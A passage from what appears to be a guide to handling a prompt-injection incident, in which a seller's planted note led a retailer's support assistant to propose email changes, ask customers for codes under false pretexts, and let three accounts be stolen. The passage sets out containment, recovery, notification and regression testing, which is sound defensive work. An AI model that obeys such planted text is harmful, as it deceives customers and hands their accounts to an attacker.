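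| Switch off the affected action | Security team | The dialogue team builds the switch and tests it in advance |
| Block the attacker's text and revoke credentials | Security team | The dialogue team removes the text from saved conversations |
| Find affected customers | Dialogue team | The security team checks the search for gaps |
| Reverse the actions | Dialogue team | Customer service verifies the owners of stolen accounts |
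| Notify customers and authorities | Security team | Lawyers decide whom the company must tell, and by when |
| Fix the fault and add the case to the tests | Dialogue team | The security team attacks the fix |

The security team is responsible for the switch because it usually has someone on duty at night. That person must be able to use it without first reaching a developer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends handling AI security within a company's existing security arrangements, including incident response, so the retailer doesn't need a separate emergency team for its assistant.

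The switch should turn off individual actions, so that the retailer can stop `change_email` and still answer questions about deliveries. Meta, by contrast, disabled its whole support tool. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests limiting a misused agent to tools that only read data. The tool has to check the switch on every call and not rely on an earlier check. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over part of a support agent and reaches sensitive account functions because the agent relies on permissions it stored earlier. Turning off actions does not help if the harm is false information in the reply. In that case, the team has to remove the source of the false information.

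The source here is seller 31's note. The team blocks it, suspends his login and undoes the update that let sellers' notes reach the model. It also searches saved conversations for the note, because a customer who returns the next day would otherwise bring it back into the model's input. It ends every session on the three stolen accounts and cancels any password reset links. If a poisoned tool had caused the attack, the team would also have to replace every key the tool could have read.

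The dialogue team finds the affected customers by searching the log for every turn that contained any version of the note. Suppose it finds 1,200 conversations. In 90 of them, the model proposed a new email address, and in three of those 90, the software changed it. Those three customers need their accounts back. The other 87 need a message if the assistant asked them for a code under a false pretext. The team should also read the assistant's replies in the remaining 1,110 conversations, since the note may have led it to make other false statements.

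The team can easily restore the old email addresses, but the thief may already have placed orders or read the customers' home addresses. The team can cancel orders that have not shipped and refund the customers for the rest. It cannot undo the exposure of the information he read, so the message to the three customers should list that information. The deadline for notifying an authority often runs from the time the company learned of the breach, so the security team has to record that time at the start.

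Finally, the dialogue team adds all five versions of the note to its regression tests, plus new versions that reword the same trick. It should switch `change_email` back on only after these tests pass and the security team has tried and failed to get around the fix.
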